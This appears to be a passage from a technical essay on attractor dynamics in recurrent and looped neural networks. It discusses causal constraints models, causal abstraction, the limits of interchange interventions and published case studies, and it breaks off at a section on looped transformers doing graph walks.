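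The reaction never changes the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, so the equilibrium depends on how much there was at the start. With the rate constants from one of their simulations, the substrate concentration settles at 0.80 if the starting total is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2. If we instead clamp the free enzyme at 1, the substrate settles at 0.51 whatever the starting amounts.

A structural causal model can't reproduce this. If we clamp every variable except the substrate, the substrate settles at a value that depends only on the clamped variables, which fully determines its structural equation. The same procedure determines the other three equations. None of the four equations contains the starting amounts, and together they have many solutions, so the model can't predict which equilibrium the unclamped reaction will reach.

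The same argument applies to the two-unit network. If we clamp q at c, p settles at tanh(2c) from any starting state, so the equation for p must be p = tanh(2q). Likewise, the equation for q must be q = tanh(2p). Without clamps, these two equations have three solutions, and they don't determine which memory the network holds. The tanh unit doesn't have this problem because it stores its bit alone. When several units maintain a memory together and we can clamp them separately, a structural causal model of their resting states may be unable to represent what they store.

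Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models as a replacement. Each constraint is an equation together with a list of the clamps under which it holds. For the two-unit network, three constraints are enough:

- p = tanh(2q), unless we clamp p
- q = tanh(2p), unless we clamp q
- p + q has the same sign as p(0) + q(0), provided that we clamp neither unit

Without clamps, the last constraint selects the correct memory and excludes the unstable point. If we clamp p, that constraint no longer applies, and the second constraint determines q. A structural causal model cannot include the last constraint, because it does not belong to any single variable and stops applying when we clamp either unit.

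Blom and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any system of differential equations with a unique path from each starting state. However, their general construction needs a separate constraint for every set of variables that one might clamp, or 2¹⁰⁰ constraints for 100 units. A shorter model is possible when the system conserves some quantity, as the reaction conserves its enzyme. A network's state stays in the same basin while the input is constant, so the basin's label is conserved and the basin map can supply the missing constraint. How much this explains depends on whether the basin has a simple description, such as the sign of p + q. If the only way to find the basin is to run the network, the constraint merely restates the result.

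Causal constraints models also handle systems that never come to rest. In a standard predator-prey model, both populations oscillate indefinitely unless they start at a fixed point. A structural causal model would still give the fixed points as solutions, whereas Blom and colleagues' constraints have no solution when the populations oscillate. The lack of a solution correctly indicates that the system doesn't settle, but it doesn't describe the oscillation. An equilibrium model of either kind would leave out the mechanism of a network whose state travels around a loop, like the one that imitates a hidden Markov model.

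Equilibrium models are poorly suited to pushes because a push, unlike a clamp, doesn't last, so it can enter the model only as a new starting state. Mooij and colleagues also point out that these models omit the rate of convergence, which the settling-time assumption requires. The unrolled model keeps both the starting state and the rate of convergence. It can also represent a clamp by fixing the same unit at every step, but it has many more variables.

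### Line attractors

For a line attractor, the high-level variable is a continuous position z. The basin map treats every point on the line as its own attractor and sends each state to the point where it would settle without further input.

The earlier two-unit example, in which each step adds b to a and then halves b, shows why the choice of map matters. Although the line runs along a, using a as the position doesn't satisfy the condition. The states (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same a, but one step later a is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The point to which the state returns is a + 2b. One step leaves this sum unchanged, because (a + b) + 2(b/2) = a + 2b. An input that adds to the two units changes the sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the current state, so the high-level rule z(t+1) = z(t) + input is exact for z = a + 2b.

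This definition fails for trained networks because they drift. If the slow eigenvalue is 0.999 instead of 1, every state eventually returns to the same fixed point, so the map gives all states the same position. This satisfies the condition but is useless. Instead, we can read off the position after the fast modes have died out and before the slow drift has had much effect. The high-level rule will then be slightly wrong at every step, so we need a bound on the accumulated error.

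Write Z for the map from states to positions. Suppose that for every state and input the explanation covers,

|Z(F(h, x)) − G(Z(h), x)| ≤ ε

Suppose also that G multiplies the difference between two positions by at most L. The errors then accumulate as in free-running prediction, with L in place of λ, so the total after T steps is at most ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). For an ideal integrator, L is 1 and this bound is Tε. The general bound also holds after a push if we translate the new state exactly and count T from the push. But it is not guaranteed if the push leads to a state where nobody has checked the one-step error.

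For example, suppose that a sentiment network's total always stays between -5 and 5 and that its slow eigenvalue is 0.999. Modeling the network as an ideal integrator ignores a leak of at most 0.005 per step, so the error over a 175-word review is at most 0.875. The high-level model is therefore certain to predict the network's label when the ideal total ends more than 0.875 from zero, but it may be wrong in closer cases. Adding the leak to the high-level rule would shrink the error but make the explanation slightly more complicated.

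Ságodi and colleagues' bound on memory error has the same form, with the greatest speed along the slow manifold in place of ε. The high-level variable also has to match the length of the trial. For their trained rings, the variable is an angle if trials are as long as those used in training, but over unlimited time it can take only the few values that the basin map distinguishes.

The definitions of Rubenstein and colleagues and of Beckers and Halpern require exact agreement, so a drifting line attractor doesn't meet them if the high-level model is an ideal integrator. As future work, Rubenstein and colleagues suggest requiring only approximate equality, because a simple model with small errors may be more useful than an exact but complicated one.

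Point attractors need a different kind of bound, because a stored bit is either right or wrong. If the high-level rule gives the wrong next attractor with probability at most 0.001 at each step, the chance that it disagrees with the network at least once in 100 steps is at most 10 percent. This bound holds even if the mistakes tend to occur together, but only for the inputs and pushes for which we estimated the per-step probability.

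### Comparison with topological conjugacy

Dynamical systems theory has its own criterion for when two systems are equivalent. Two systems F and G are topologically conjugate if some continuous map φ, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h))

for every state h. With inputs, the same φ has to work for every input. The equation closely resembles the one that the basin map satisfies when a valid rule G exists:

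B(F(h, x)) = G(B(h), x)

Conjugacy differs from abstraction mainly in that φ must have an inverse, so it can't merge states. A network with infinitely many states is therefore never conjugate to a model with two. An abstraction can ignore the bystander tanh unit, but conjugacy can't, because the system with that unit has one more dimension than the system without it. However, conjugacy preserves details that the basin map discards, such as the number of saddles and the routes between them. If an explanation claims that the state passes a particular saddle on its way to a new memory, a successful test of the basin model is no evidence for that claim.

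Conjugacy must also hold at every step, whereas an abstraction can align the two models only at selected times. With pulses of +1 and −1, for instance, one high-level step can correspond to three network steps, one with a pulse and two without input. The rule that the bit stays the same is then exact for every starting state above 0.94 or below −0.94. The states in between have no high-level counterpart, so the high-level model makes no predictions about pushes there.

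Conjugacy is too strict for a drifting line attractor. An ideal integrator without input has infinitely many fixed points, and a leaky one with an eigenvalue of 0.999 has only one, so they aren't conjugate, even if they behave similarly over a trial. Conjugacy is too lenient for other comparisons. The systems h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) and h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) are conjugate, through a map that raises the size of h to the power 0.152 and keeps its sign. But the first has a time constant of about 1.4 steps and the second about 9.5. After five steps, 3 percent of a disturbance remains in the first system and 59 percent in the second.

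## Can one intervene on an attractor, or only on the state?

In the basin model, setting the variable A(t) moves the network from one attractor to another. The attractors themselves are properties of the update function F, not variables in the model or the network. Overwriting the hidden state does not change F, so every fixed point stays in place.

### Changing the bit and changing the memory

Suppose the tanh unit rests at +0.96 and we overwrite its state with −0.96 from another run. This interchange intervention flips the bit, and a second one would flip it back.

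Now leave the state at +0.96 and lower the recurrent weight from 2 to 0.8:

h(t+1) = tanh(0.8h(t) + u(t))

Without input, each step shrinks the state to less than 80 percent of its previous value, so 0 is the only fixed point. The weakened unit's state falls through 0.64, 0.47, 0.36 and 0.28, and reaches 0.07 after ten steps. Its sign stays the same, since 0.8h has the same sign as h, but at that point a pulse of −0.06 is enough to reverse it. The intact unit at rest flips only if a negative pulse is larger than 1.92 in magnitude.

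The weight change has to last. If the weight is 0.8 for one step and then returns to 2, the state drops to 0.64 and climbs back to 0.96, just as it would after a push to 0.64. Even after ten steps at 0.8, an undisturbed state climbs back above 0.94 within six steps once the weight returns to 2.

An experimenter can also alter attractors by setting values and holding them in place. A constant input of 0.6 removes the tanh unit's lower memory, and so does clamping another unit that supplies the same 0.6. A one-time swap of the hidden state can't do this. Overwriting the state at every step with the weakened unit's values (0.64, 0.47 and so on) isn't enough either. It reproduces one run, but a pulse of +3 would have no effect on the overwritten unit, while it would change the weakened unit's state.

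### Making the update rule a variable

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions as hard interventions, which replace a mechanism with a constant. They also define two broader kinds. A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with any other function, and an "interventional" replaces it with one that may depend on the original mechanism. Setting the tanh unit's weight to 0.8 is a soft intervention, while multiplying the weight by 0.4 is an interventional because the new weight depends on the old one.

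Geiger and colleagues prove that soft interventions on single variables, together with all their combinations, behave like hard interventions on a new set of variables. The value of each new variable is the mechanism that determines one of the original variables. For the tanh unit, the update rule at step t becomes a variable M(t) with values such as "weight 2" and "weight 0.8". One can therefore intervene on an attractor by setting M(t) at every step to a rule without that attractor.

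The proof requires that interventions on different variables can be applied in either order, and that a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Setting the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.8 leaves it at 0.8. But if the weight starts at 2, multiplying it by 0.4 twice leaves 0.32 instead of 0.8, so repeated scaling doesn't behave like setting a variable. A lesion experiment that scales weights can avoid the problem by recording the final weight instead of the factor.

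A soft intervention replaces a unit's whole rule, so it can't set the weight while keeping whatever bias the unit had, but some interventionals can. Geiger and colleagues give the example of fixing one digit of a number and leaving the others alone, and they show that such operations behave like hard interventions. Setting w or b in the family of rules tanh(wh + b + u) also behaves like a hard intervention.

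With both parameters available, we can remove one memory and keep the other where it was:

| Weight and bias | Stable points | What happens to a unit that starts at −0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (intact) | −0.96 and +0.96 | Stays at −0.96 |
| 1.8 and 0 | −0.93 and +0.93 | Settles at −0.93 |
| 1.5 and +0.48 | +0.96 | Crosses 0 on the fifth step and settles at +0.96 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0 | Shrinks to −0.07 in ten steps |

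Changing the weight alone can't do this, because without a bias the rule treats positive and negative states symmetrically and the two memories disappear together.

### An evaluation with altered networks

Geiger and colleagues provide a general template for scoring an explanation. Besides the maps for states (τ) and for interventions (ω), it needs a probability distribution over interventions and a measure of similarity. With the average as the summary, the score is

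average over interventions i of Sim( τ(N under i), H under ω(i) )

where N is the network and H the high-level model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which every i is a swap and Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The template also allows interventions that change weights.

For a fixed-point explanation, an evaluation could go like this:

1. Change some weights or biases of the trained network.
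2. Search for the fixed points of the altered network, and use them and their eigenvalues to write down the new high-level rule.
3. Predict the output for a set of inputs and pushes.
4. Run the altered network on them and record how often the prediction is right.

The researcher has to make the predictions before the run, so they can't find the new basins by simulating the altered network on the test trials.

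The set of changes should include some that leave the attractors in place, like the reduction to 1.8. Otherwise a network that fails after any damage would appear to confirm the explanation. The high-level model also needs more than the number of attractors, because the last two rows of the table both have one stable point, but one unit settles at a value read as a positive bit and the other settles near zero.

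This test would refute an explanation based on the bystander tanh unit, which the readout ignores. Lowering that unit's weight to 0.8 removes its attractors. If the explanation were right, the output would then fade, but it doesn't change. In a large network, the main difficulty is finding weight changes that remove one attractor and leave the rest of the dynamics nearly intact. Every altered network also needs its own fixed-point search.

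### Does citing an attractor explain anything?

An attractor is a property of the network's dynamics rather than a part of the network, such as a unit or a connection. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a model built from such properties can explain behaviour or only describe it.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between those variables to causal relations in the mechanism. The best reason for this requirement is that it rules out models that predict well without explaining, such as an equation for the bystander unit.

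The unit that drives the readout passes easily. The variable h corresponds to its activity and the weight to its self-connection. Its attractors are not components, but they result from an organizational feature, the loop that the self-connection forms. Kaplan and Craver also tend to think that dynamical models of the brain omit relevant detail, such as ion channels. That complaint applies less to a trained network, because its weights and update equation are the complete mechanism and mathematically determine the attractors.

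Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, defend explanations of cognition in terms of large-scale neural dynamics. On their view, a model is a sufficient explanation if it describes the observed phenomena and can "predict what would have happened had circumstances been different". One reason to accept this view is that one set of equations can cover many systems whose small parts differ, and another is that predicting what would have happened is harder than fitting data. But the standard depends on which circumstances count. The bystander equation passes if only the inputs may differ, but fails if the weights may differ too, because it wrongly predicts that weakening the bystander would change the output.

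James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation makes this second reading explicit. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) summarises the theory as saying that we explain a phenomenon by citing causes that, if changed, would change the phenomenon. By this test, the weight of the unit that drives the readout is a cause, because lowering it makes the unit's memory vulnerable to weak pulses, but the bystander's weight is not, because lowering it has no effect on the output.

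It is less clear that the attractors are a cause in addition to the weight. We can't change them while holding the weight, the bias and the input fixed, so no experiment can separate their effect from that of the parameters. One argument for citing them anyway comes from an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, which Geiger and colleagues discuss. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, without a bias the tanh unit has two attractors at any weight above 1. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 keeps them, while lowering it by the same amount, from 2 to 1, removes them. We therefore explain the unit's memory better by saying that it has two attractors than by saying that its weight is 2.

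Ross's own defence of dynamical models starts from a different question. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin found crab neurons whose firing rate rises smoothly from zero as the injected current increases. Researchers have since found this behaviour, class I excitability, in neurons with very different ion channels. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986 that models in which firing begins through one particular kind of bifurcation, or qualitative change in the dynamics, all reduce to a single equation:

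θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is the neuron's position on a circle that runs from rest through the spike and back, and r is the input. When r is negative, the neuron has a stable resting point and an unstable threshold. These merge at r = 0, much as two of the tanh unit's fixed points merge under a constant input. When r is positive, the neuron fires at a rate of √r/π in the equation's time units, so the rate rises smoothly from zero as r increases.

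Ross argues that θ does not correspond to any component of the cell, so the model fails Kaplan and Craver's demand. The model still helps explain why such different neurons behave alike, because the reduction shows which details make no difference. Ross concedes that without the reduction, the equation might only describe the behaviour.

A similar reduction works for the tanh unit. If we replace tanh with another smooth, symmetric S-shaped curve of slope 1 at the centre, then for weights just above 1 the change per step is roughly (w − 1)h − ch³. The constant c depends on the curve, and rescaling h removes it. This explains why all these units acquire two memories as the weight passes 1. At a weight of 2, the formula still gives the tanh unit two memories, but it puts them at ±0.61 instead of ±0.96. The bystander has the same reduced form, so although Ross's kind of explanation can account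 for a behaviour that many networks share, it can't identify which unit a particular network relies on.

Barack (2020), in *Mental Kinematics*, argues that dynamical systems and mechanisms are distinct even when they occupy the same neurons. The main example is a parietal area in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots, where firing rates climb towards a threshold as evidence accumulates. If some neurons were silenced and others produced the same climb, the mechanism would have changed but the accumulation would continue. On error trials the climb is much weaker, although the neurons and their connections are the same. Behaviour therefore follows the dynamics more closely than it follows the parts. Barack calls such explanations "pseudomechanistic" because they cite something that produces the behaviour but isn't a mechanism in the usual sense.

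The tanh unit supports the first half of this argument, because we could replace it with the pair of units that excite each other and the network would still store one bit in two attractors. It also supports the second half, because lowering the weight to 0.8 keeps the same parts but removes the two attractors. A defender of mechanisms can reply that connection strength is part of a mechanism's organization, so changing the weight changes the mechanism. The error trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because a different input or starting state could have caused the errors. For example, a pulse too weak to flip the tanh unit leads to the wrong output even though both attractors are intact. Barack also acknowledges that the silencing case is speculative.

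The dispute continues, with Hölken (2024) arguing in *Causal Explanations in Neuroscience* that a dynamical framework explains better than a mechanistic one how a population of neurons contributes to behaviour.

### What a computation requires

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the interventionist view to the claim that a system performs a computation. Under their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements a computational model only if that model is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a one-to-one change of variables. Trained networks often need such a change. For example, a network that judged whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation matched the proposed algorithm only after a rotation of its hidden layer.

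They also argue that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. The tanh unit's state meets all three conditions because it carries the sign of the last strong pulse, the readout uses that sign, and a push across 0 makes the state wrong. The bystander's state fails the second condition. The attractors fail the first, since they are the same whichever pulse arrived. Attractors could carry information only in a network where a lasting input, such as a cue for the current task, changes which attractors exist.

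The principle gives a necessary condition, which a network without attractors can meet. Under the earlier rule for pulses of +3 and −3, the bit takes the sign of each pulse and otherwise stays the same. If the bit is read out as the sign of the state, this rule is as exact at a weight of 0.8 as at 2, because at 0.8 the state shrinks but never changes sign by itself, and a pulse of 3 always overrides it. Both units meet the condition for the same computation, so meeting it is no evidence that attractors hold the bit.

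Adding weak pulses to the test distinguishes the intact unit from the weakened one. When a unit at −0.96 receives a pulse of +1, the intact unit recovers, while the weakened one jumps to +0.23.

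## Do interchange interventions on recurrent networks detect attractors?

Weak pulses distinguish an intact tanh unit from a weakened one, but an interchange intervention uses only the pulses in its test set and the states they produce, so it may miss the difference if the set contains no weak pulses. Researchers have used interchange interventions on trained recurrent networks to locate counts, sequences and remembered routes. A successful intervention shows where a network stores information, but it may not show whether an attractor maintains it.

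### Swapping a count

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* describes GRUs and LSTMs that learned to count. Each network reads between 1 and 20 item tokens and then a trigger token, after which it must produce one response token per item, followed by an end token. At least two programs could do this. An "up-down" program keeps a single count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and stops at zero. An "up-up" program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

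Suppose the base run has read two items and the source run one. The researchers replace the base's count with the source's, and the network then reads two more items and the trigger. Under the up-down program, it should respond three times instead of four. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions for each variable, and counted a swap as successful only if the network got every later predictable token right. For the alignment map, they tried rotations and a wider class of invertible linear maps that can stretch and skew the axes. The table gives the IIA for the GRUs.

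| Item tokens | Map | Single count (up-down) | Item count (up-up) | Response count (up-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds, different from the response token | Rotation | 95% | 48% | 42% |
| Three kinds, different from the response token | Linear | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Same as the response token | Rotation | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| Same as the response token | Linear | 99% | 97% | 98% |

In the first task, rotations clearly favour the up-down program. In the second, rotations find neither program in the GRUs, while the wider class of maps finds both. The researchers suggest this happens because the programs are closely related. The single count is the item count minus the response count, and a map with skewed axes can express one variable in terms of the others. As a check, they tried a third program, which changes its step size after the trigger. Linear maps reached 72 percent for it in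 the first task and 89 percent in the second, so they don't fit every program equally well. But 89 percent might have looked like a success without a better program to compare it with.

A successful swap reveals something about how the state changes over time, because the network has to carry the inserted count forward and add later items to it. Two-layer transformers trained on the first task instead recount the tokens at every step, so replacing their most recent hidden state left the behaviour unchanged on 96 percent of trials.

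Carrying a count forward doesn't require an attractor, though. Almost every token the recurrent networks received during a trial changed the count, so they hardly ever had to keep it constant. A counter that receives an item token at every step has no fixed points within its range, because the count keeps rising. To look for a line attractor, an analyst would have to choose an input that the networks never received in training, such as zero. The researchers trained some of their transformers with filler tokens that leave the count unchanged. Training recurrent networks with those tokens would create waiting periods during which a line attractor could be useful.

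Swaps failed more often as the counts and the differences between the two runs grew, and the increase was fairly smooth. This fits a count stored as a position on a continuous scale, but large counts were also rarer in training, which could produce the same pattern.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended the swap to pairs of networks. The method trains a rotation and a scale factor for each network, moves part of one network's state into the other, and checks whether the receiving network behaves accordingly. The transfers must work in both directions. Some of the networks had to output the number of items modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant reports that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

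A network that counts modulo 4 has to represent only four values, so it could use a small cycle of states instead of a long line. A failed transfer might therefore mean that the two networks have different dynamics, or that they have similar dynamics but encode the value differently. A successful transfer doesn't show that the dynamics are similar either, because the receiving network carries the value forward by its own dynamics, which may not resemble the other network's.

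### A code that linear swaps miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95 percent of the sequences correctly, and those with 128 or more units repeated nearly all of them correctly.

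Their first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the hidden state. The second was that each set stores a pair of neighbouring tokens. They tested both with a variant of distributed alignment search. Neither held in the smallest networks, so they proposed a third.

The small GRUs store a sequence in what Csordás and colleagues call "onion representations". A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its magnitude indicates its position. The number 3.72 similarly stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in order, on one axis but at different scales. To read them, one takes the largest part, 3, subtracts it, and continues with 0.72. To change the second digit from 7 to 5, one subtracts 0.2. The network likewise outputs the dominant token, receives it back as its next input, and removes it from the state, which exposes the next token.

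They tested this by replacing one token at position j:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

The vectors e_new and e_old are learned codes for the new and old tokens. The learned scale s(j) consists mainly of an exponential in j. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
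| Separate directions for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions at different scales | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first row comes from a harder test, because its swaps replaced about half the tokens at once, while the other tests replaced one. But a single-token comparison at 64 units still gives 1 percent against 87 percent. The scaled replacement isn't formally an interchange intervention, though Csordás and colleagues argue that it is equivalent to one.

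An analyst who tried only rotations would have concluded that the small networks have no variable for each position. The scaled replacement in the last row also works in large networks that do have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales can imitate the way those networks store tokens. Success with this intervention therefore doesn't identify the code by itself.

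The GRU's equations suggest a way to store tokens without attractors. A GRU computes its next state as

h(t+1) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(t) + z ⊙ c(t)

where c(t) is a candidate for the new state and z, the update gate, determines how much of it to let in. When z is close to 0, the state barely changes, whatever its value. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually while the network read the sequence. In the largest, individual gates closed sharply at different positions. A closed gate preserves a stored token, but it preserves an error equally well. In the decimal code, a push of 0.03 turns 3.72 into 3.75 and changes the last digit. Correcting such errors would require an attractor for every possible sequence, and there are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens. It seems unlikely that a 64-unit network corrects errors in this way, but replacing tokens doesn't test it.

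### Transplanting a settled state

Researchers have also transplanted states that the network reached after settling. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent networks that control agents in mazes and simple games. In the maze task, the agent attempts the same 10 × 10 maze many times, seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Each new attempt returns the agent to the start without resetting its hidden state. After some exploration, the agent repeats one route, and its hidden state traces the same closed loop on every attempt.

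Li and colleagues tested whether the loop attracts nearby states by running pairs of trials that began a tiny distance apart. The distance shrank in trained networks and grew in random ones. When they made larger changes to either the hidden state or the agent's position, the hidden state returned to the loop. They conclude that the agent and its maze together have an attracting limit cycle, the counterpart of a fixed point in a system that comes to rest.

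Li and colleagues ran the transplant as a separate experiment on GRU agents in mazes. An agent that starts with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on the best route. When they gave an agent a hidden state from a settled run, the most common settling time fell to about 50 steps. The transplanted state therefore contains most of what the agent would otherwise have to learn by exploring.

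They then used canonical correlation analysis to look for the part of the state responsible. This statistical method finds the directions in the hidden state whose values correlate most strongly with the shape of the route. When they kept the top directions and replaced everything else with noise, the gain remained and the peak stayed at about 50 steps. When they replaced only the top directions, the gain disappeared and the peak returned to about 250 steps. The amount of noise can't easily explain the difference, because the intervention that preserved the gain randomised far more directions.

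This is good evidence that these directions carry the memory of the route. It is weaker evidence that the agent depends on the loop's attraction, because a memory that never corrected errors would pass the same tests. When a transplanted state already lies on the loop, there is no error for the attraction to correct. The runs that kept only the top directions did start away from the loop, but the published histograms give only settling times. Recording whether the hidden states in those runs returned to the loop would have tested attraction and performance together.

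Some of the correction could also come from the maze, since an agent that takes its usual route sees the usual walls. This doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' claim, which concerns the agent and the maze together. But attributing the attraction to the network alone would require replaying identical observations to the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

### Two ways to store one bit

In trained networks, it is hard to know what a swap misses, because nobody knows the mechanism in advance. A comparison between two tiny memories avoids this problem. One is the familiar tanh unit with a weight of 2, and the other is a latch:

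h(t+1) = clip(h(t) + u(t), −1, 1)

The function clip replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. Both memories receive pulses of +3 and −3, with no input between pulses, and must output the sign of the last pulse. A pulse of +3 takes the latch to 1 from any state it can be in, and a pulse of −3 takes it to −1. The tanh unit settles at +0.96 or −0.96, and both memories give the correct sign on every trial.

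Every state of the latch between −1 and 1 is a fixed point with an eigenvalue of 1, so the latch stays wherever its last input or disturbance left it and, unlike the tanh unit, has no point attractors.

Interchange interventions on settled states don't reveal this difference. Suppose the last pulse was −3 in the base run and +3 in the source run. Copying the source's state into the base run sets the tanh unit to 0.96 and the latch to 1. Both then output a positive bit until the next pulse, as a one-bit causal model predicts. The other combinations of base and source also succeed, so both memories have an IIA of 100 percent.

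Causal scrubbing gives the same result. In either memory, settled states that store the same bit are the same number, so swapping them can't change the output, and the explanation recovers 100 percent of the loss.

We now push each memory by −0.6, wait several steps, and push again. The first push takes the tanh unit from 0.96 to 0.36. The unit then returns to 0.96 through 0.61, 0.84 and 0.93, so the second push starts from the same value as the first and is just as harmless. The latch goes from 1 to 0.4 and stays there, so the second push takes it to −0.2, which flips the bit.

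| Test | Tanh unit | Latch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | All correct | All correct |
| Interchange of settled states | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbing with settled states | 100% | 100% |
| Cutting the self-connection | Bit lost | Bit lost |
| One push of −0.6 | Bit kept | Bit kept |
| Two pushes of −0.6, several steps apart | Bit kept | Bit flipped |

The interval between the pushes matters because, without an update in between, they would add up to −1.2 and flip the tanh unit too. An experimenter who recorded only the sign of the output, rather than the hidden state, would need the second push to see the difference, since one push changes the hidden states differently but leaves both bits positive.

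This difference would matter in practice if the memories were noisy. Suppose a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifts the state at every step. The latch can't undo these shifts, so it drifts from 1 to 0 in only about 400 steps on average. The tanh unit pulls its state back after every shift and would practically never lose its bit.

### Why more swaps wouldn't help

The latch would pass the interchange test even if we inserted every possible value instead of only two. If we set it to 0.4, its bit stays positive until the next pulse of −3, and if we set it to −0.2, its bit stays negative until the next pulse of +3. A high-level model that assigns each state the bit given by its sign therefore predicts the latch perfectly, so the latch meets the causal-abstraction standard for these pulses as fully as the tanh unit does.

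Unlike these interventions, a push adds to the current state instead of setting a value. For the latch, the effect of "subtract 0.6" on the bit depends on whether the state was 1 or 0.4, which can't be determined from the bit alone. For a tanh unit that has had time to settle, "subtract 0.6" never changes the bit, because attraction has erased the history that the high-level model leaves out.

Swaps can also reveal the difference if we change the inputs. Suppose trials also contain pulses of −0.6, several steps apart, which should leave the bit unchanged. One such pulse takes a latch at 1 to 0.4. If we copy that state into a base run that receives another pulse of −0.6, the bit flips, but the one-bit model predicts that it won't. The tanh unit passes the same test. But the latch would also fail on ordinary trials with two weak pulses in a row, so the experimenter wouldn't need a swap to detect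 the problem.

Pushes can also mislead, because they can reveal attractors that don't affect the output. Suppose a latch drives the readout and a tanh unit doesn't affect it. Pushing the tanh unit reveals two attractors, and swapping the latch's state changes the output as predicted. An experimenter who ran each test on a different part of the network could wrongly conclude that the attractors store the bit the network uses. The pushes have to act on the same directions as the swaps, and the experimenter has to check the final output as well as whether the state returns after a push.

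In a trained network, a partial swap would do this. For memories such as these two, one would replace h with

h + 0.3(h_source − h_base)

which moves the state 30 percent of the way from one stored value to the other. After a wait, one would add the same displacement again. A network with point attractors returns after each move, while a network without attraction ends up 60 percent of the way across. The border between two basins need not lie halfway, so the experimenter should try several fractions.

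A similar test would work on the counting networks if their training includes filler tokens. Suppose the count is 5 and the experimenter raises it by 0.3, waits, and raises it by 0.3 again. On an ideal line attractor, the count would then be 5.6. After five responses 0.6 would remain, so a network that rounds to the nearest whole number would respond a sixth time. A network with a separate attractor for each number would return to 5 after each push and respond five times. A swap that missed the intended count by 0.3 would succeed in both networks, because an error of 0.3 rounds to zero.

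Which outcome counts as a success depends on the explanation. For a line-attractor explanation, it would be 5.6.

### Fixed points in looped language models

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input. Each pass is one time step, and the hidden state is the activity at all the token positions. Some looped transformers also feed the prompt into the block on every pass, which is called input injection. The prompt then acts as a constant input, so researchers can look for fixed points as they would in any recurrent network. They can also swap activity between runs, as they do in other transformers.

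Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems. The state quickly approached a fixed point in three of them (Huginn-0125, a version of Llama converted to loop, and Parcae) but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro. Even at the fixed point, each layer in the block changes the state, but a complete pass returns it to the same value. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They prove that attention patterns must also stop changing as the state settles, and their measurements agree.

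These results show that the fixed points exist and that the models come close to them. But untrained models have fixed points too. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and found that most kinds with input injection settled, while none without it did. In these models, as in the Continuous Thought Machine, settling can come from the architecture, so it isn't evidence of a learned computation.

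The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment that varied stability directly. It used small models in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the state carries over from one pass to the next, apart from the contribution of attention and other nonlinear parts. The models were trained with an average of 8 passes and at most 16. With ρ at 0.25, the model remained stable far beyond 16 passes, but with ρ at 1, its activity kept growing, its text predictions got worse beyond the trained range, and its layers' behaviour drifted.

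Stability therefore seems to help a model run for longer than it did in training, but this doesn't show that the model finds its answers by settling. The deterioration at ρ = 1 appeared only beyond the trained range, and Ouro works as a language model although it never settles. The models in the sweep were also trained separately, so they may differ in more than ρ. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

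An interchange intervention could be misleading here. Take a loop that settles to its input x:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 0.5x

Suppose x is 2 for the base and 6 for the source, and both runs have settled. If we copy the source's state into the base run, the state goes from 6 to 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, reaching 2.02 after eight passes. The final output hardly changes because the attractor has erased the intervention, so the state could seem to have no influence on the output, even though the output comes directly from it. If a looped model has one attractor for each prompt, a swap should have less effect the more passes follow it, and an experimenter could test this by varying the number of passes after the swap.

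### Following a walk through the loops

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) applied causal tests to small looped transformers whose intermediate results they knew. The prompt lists the connections of a 16-node ring in random order and gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model must report the node where the walk ends. A model with four layers and eight passes learned the task with all five random seeds.

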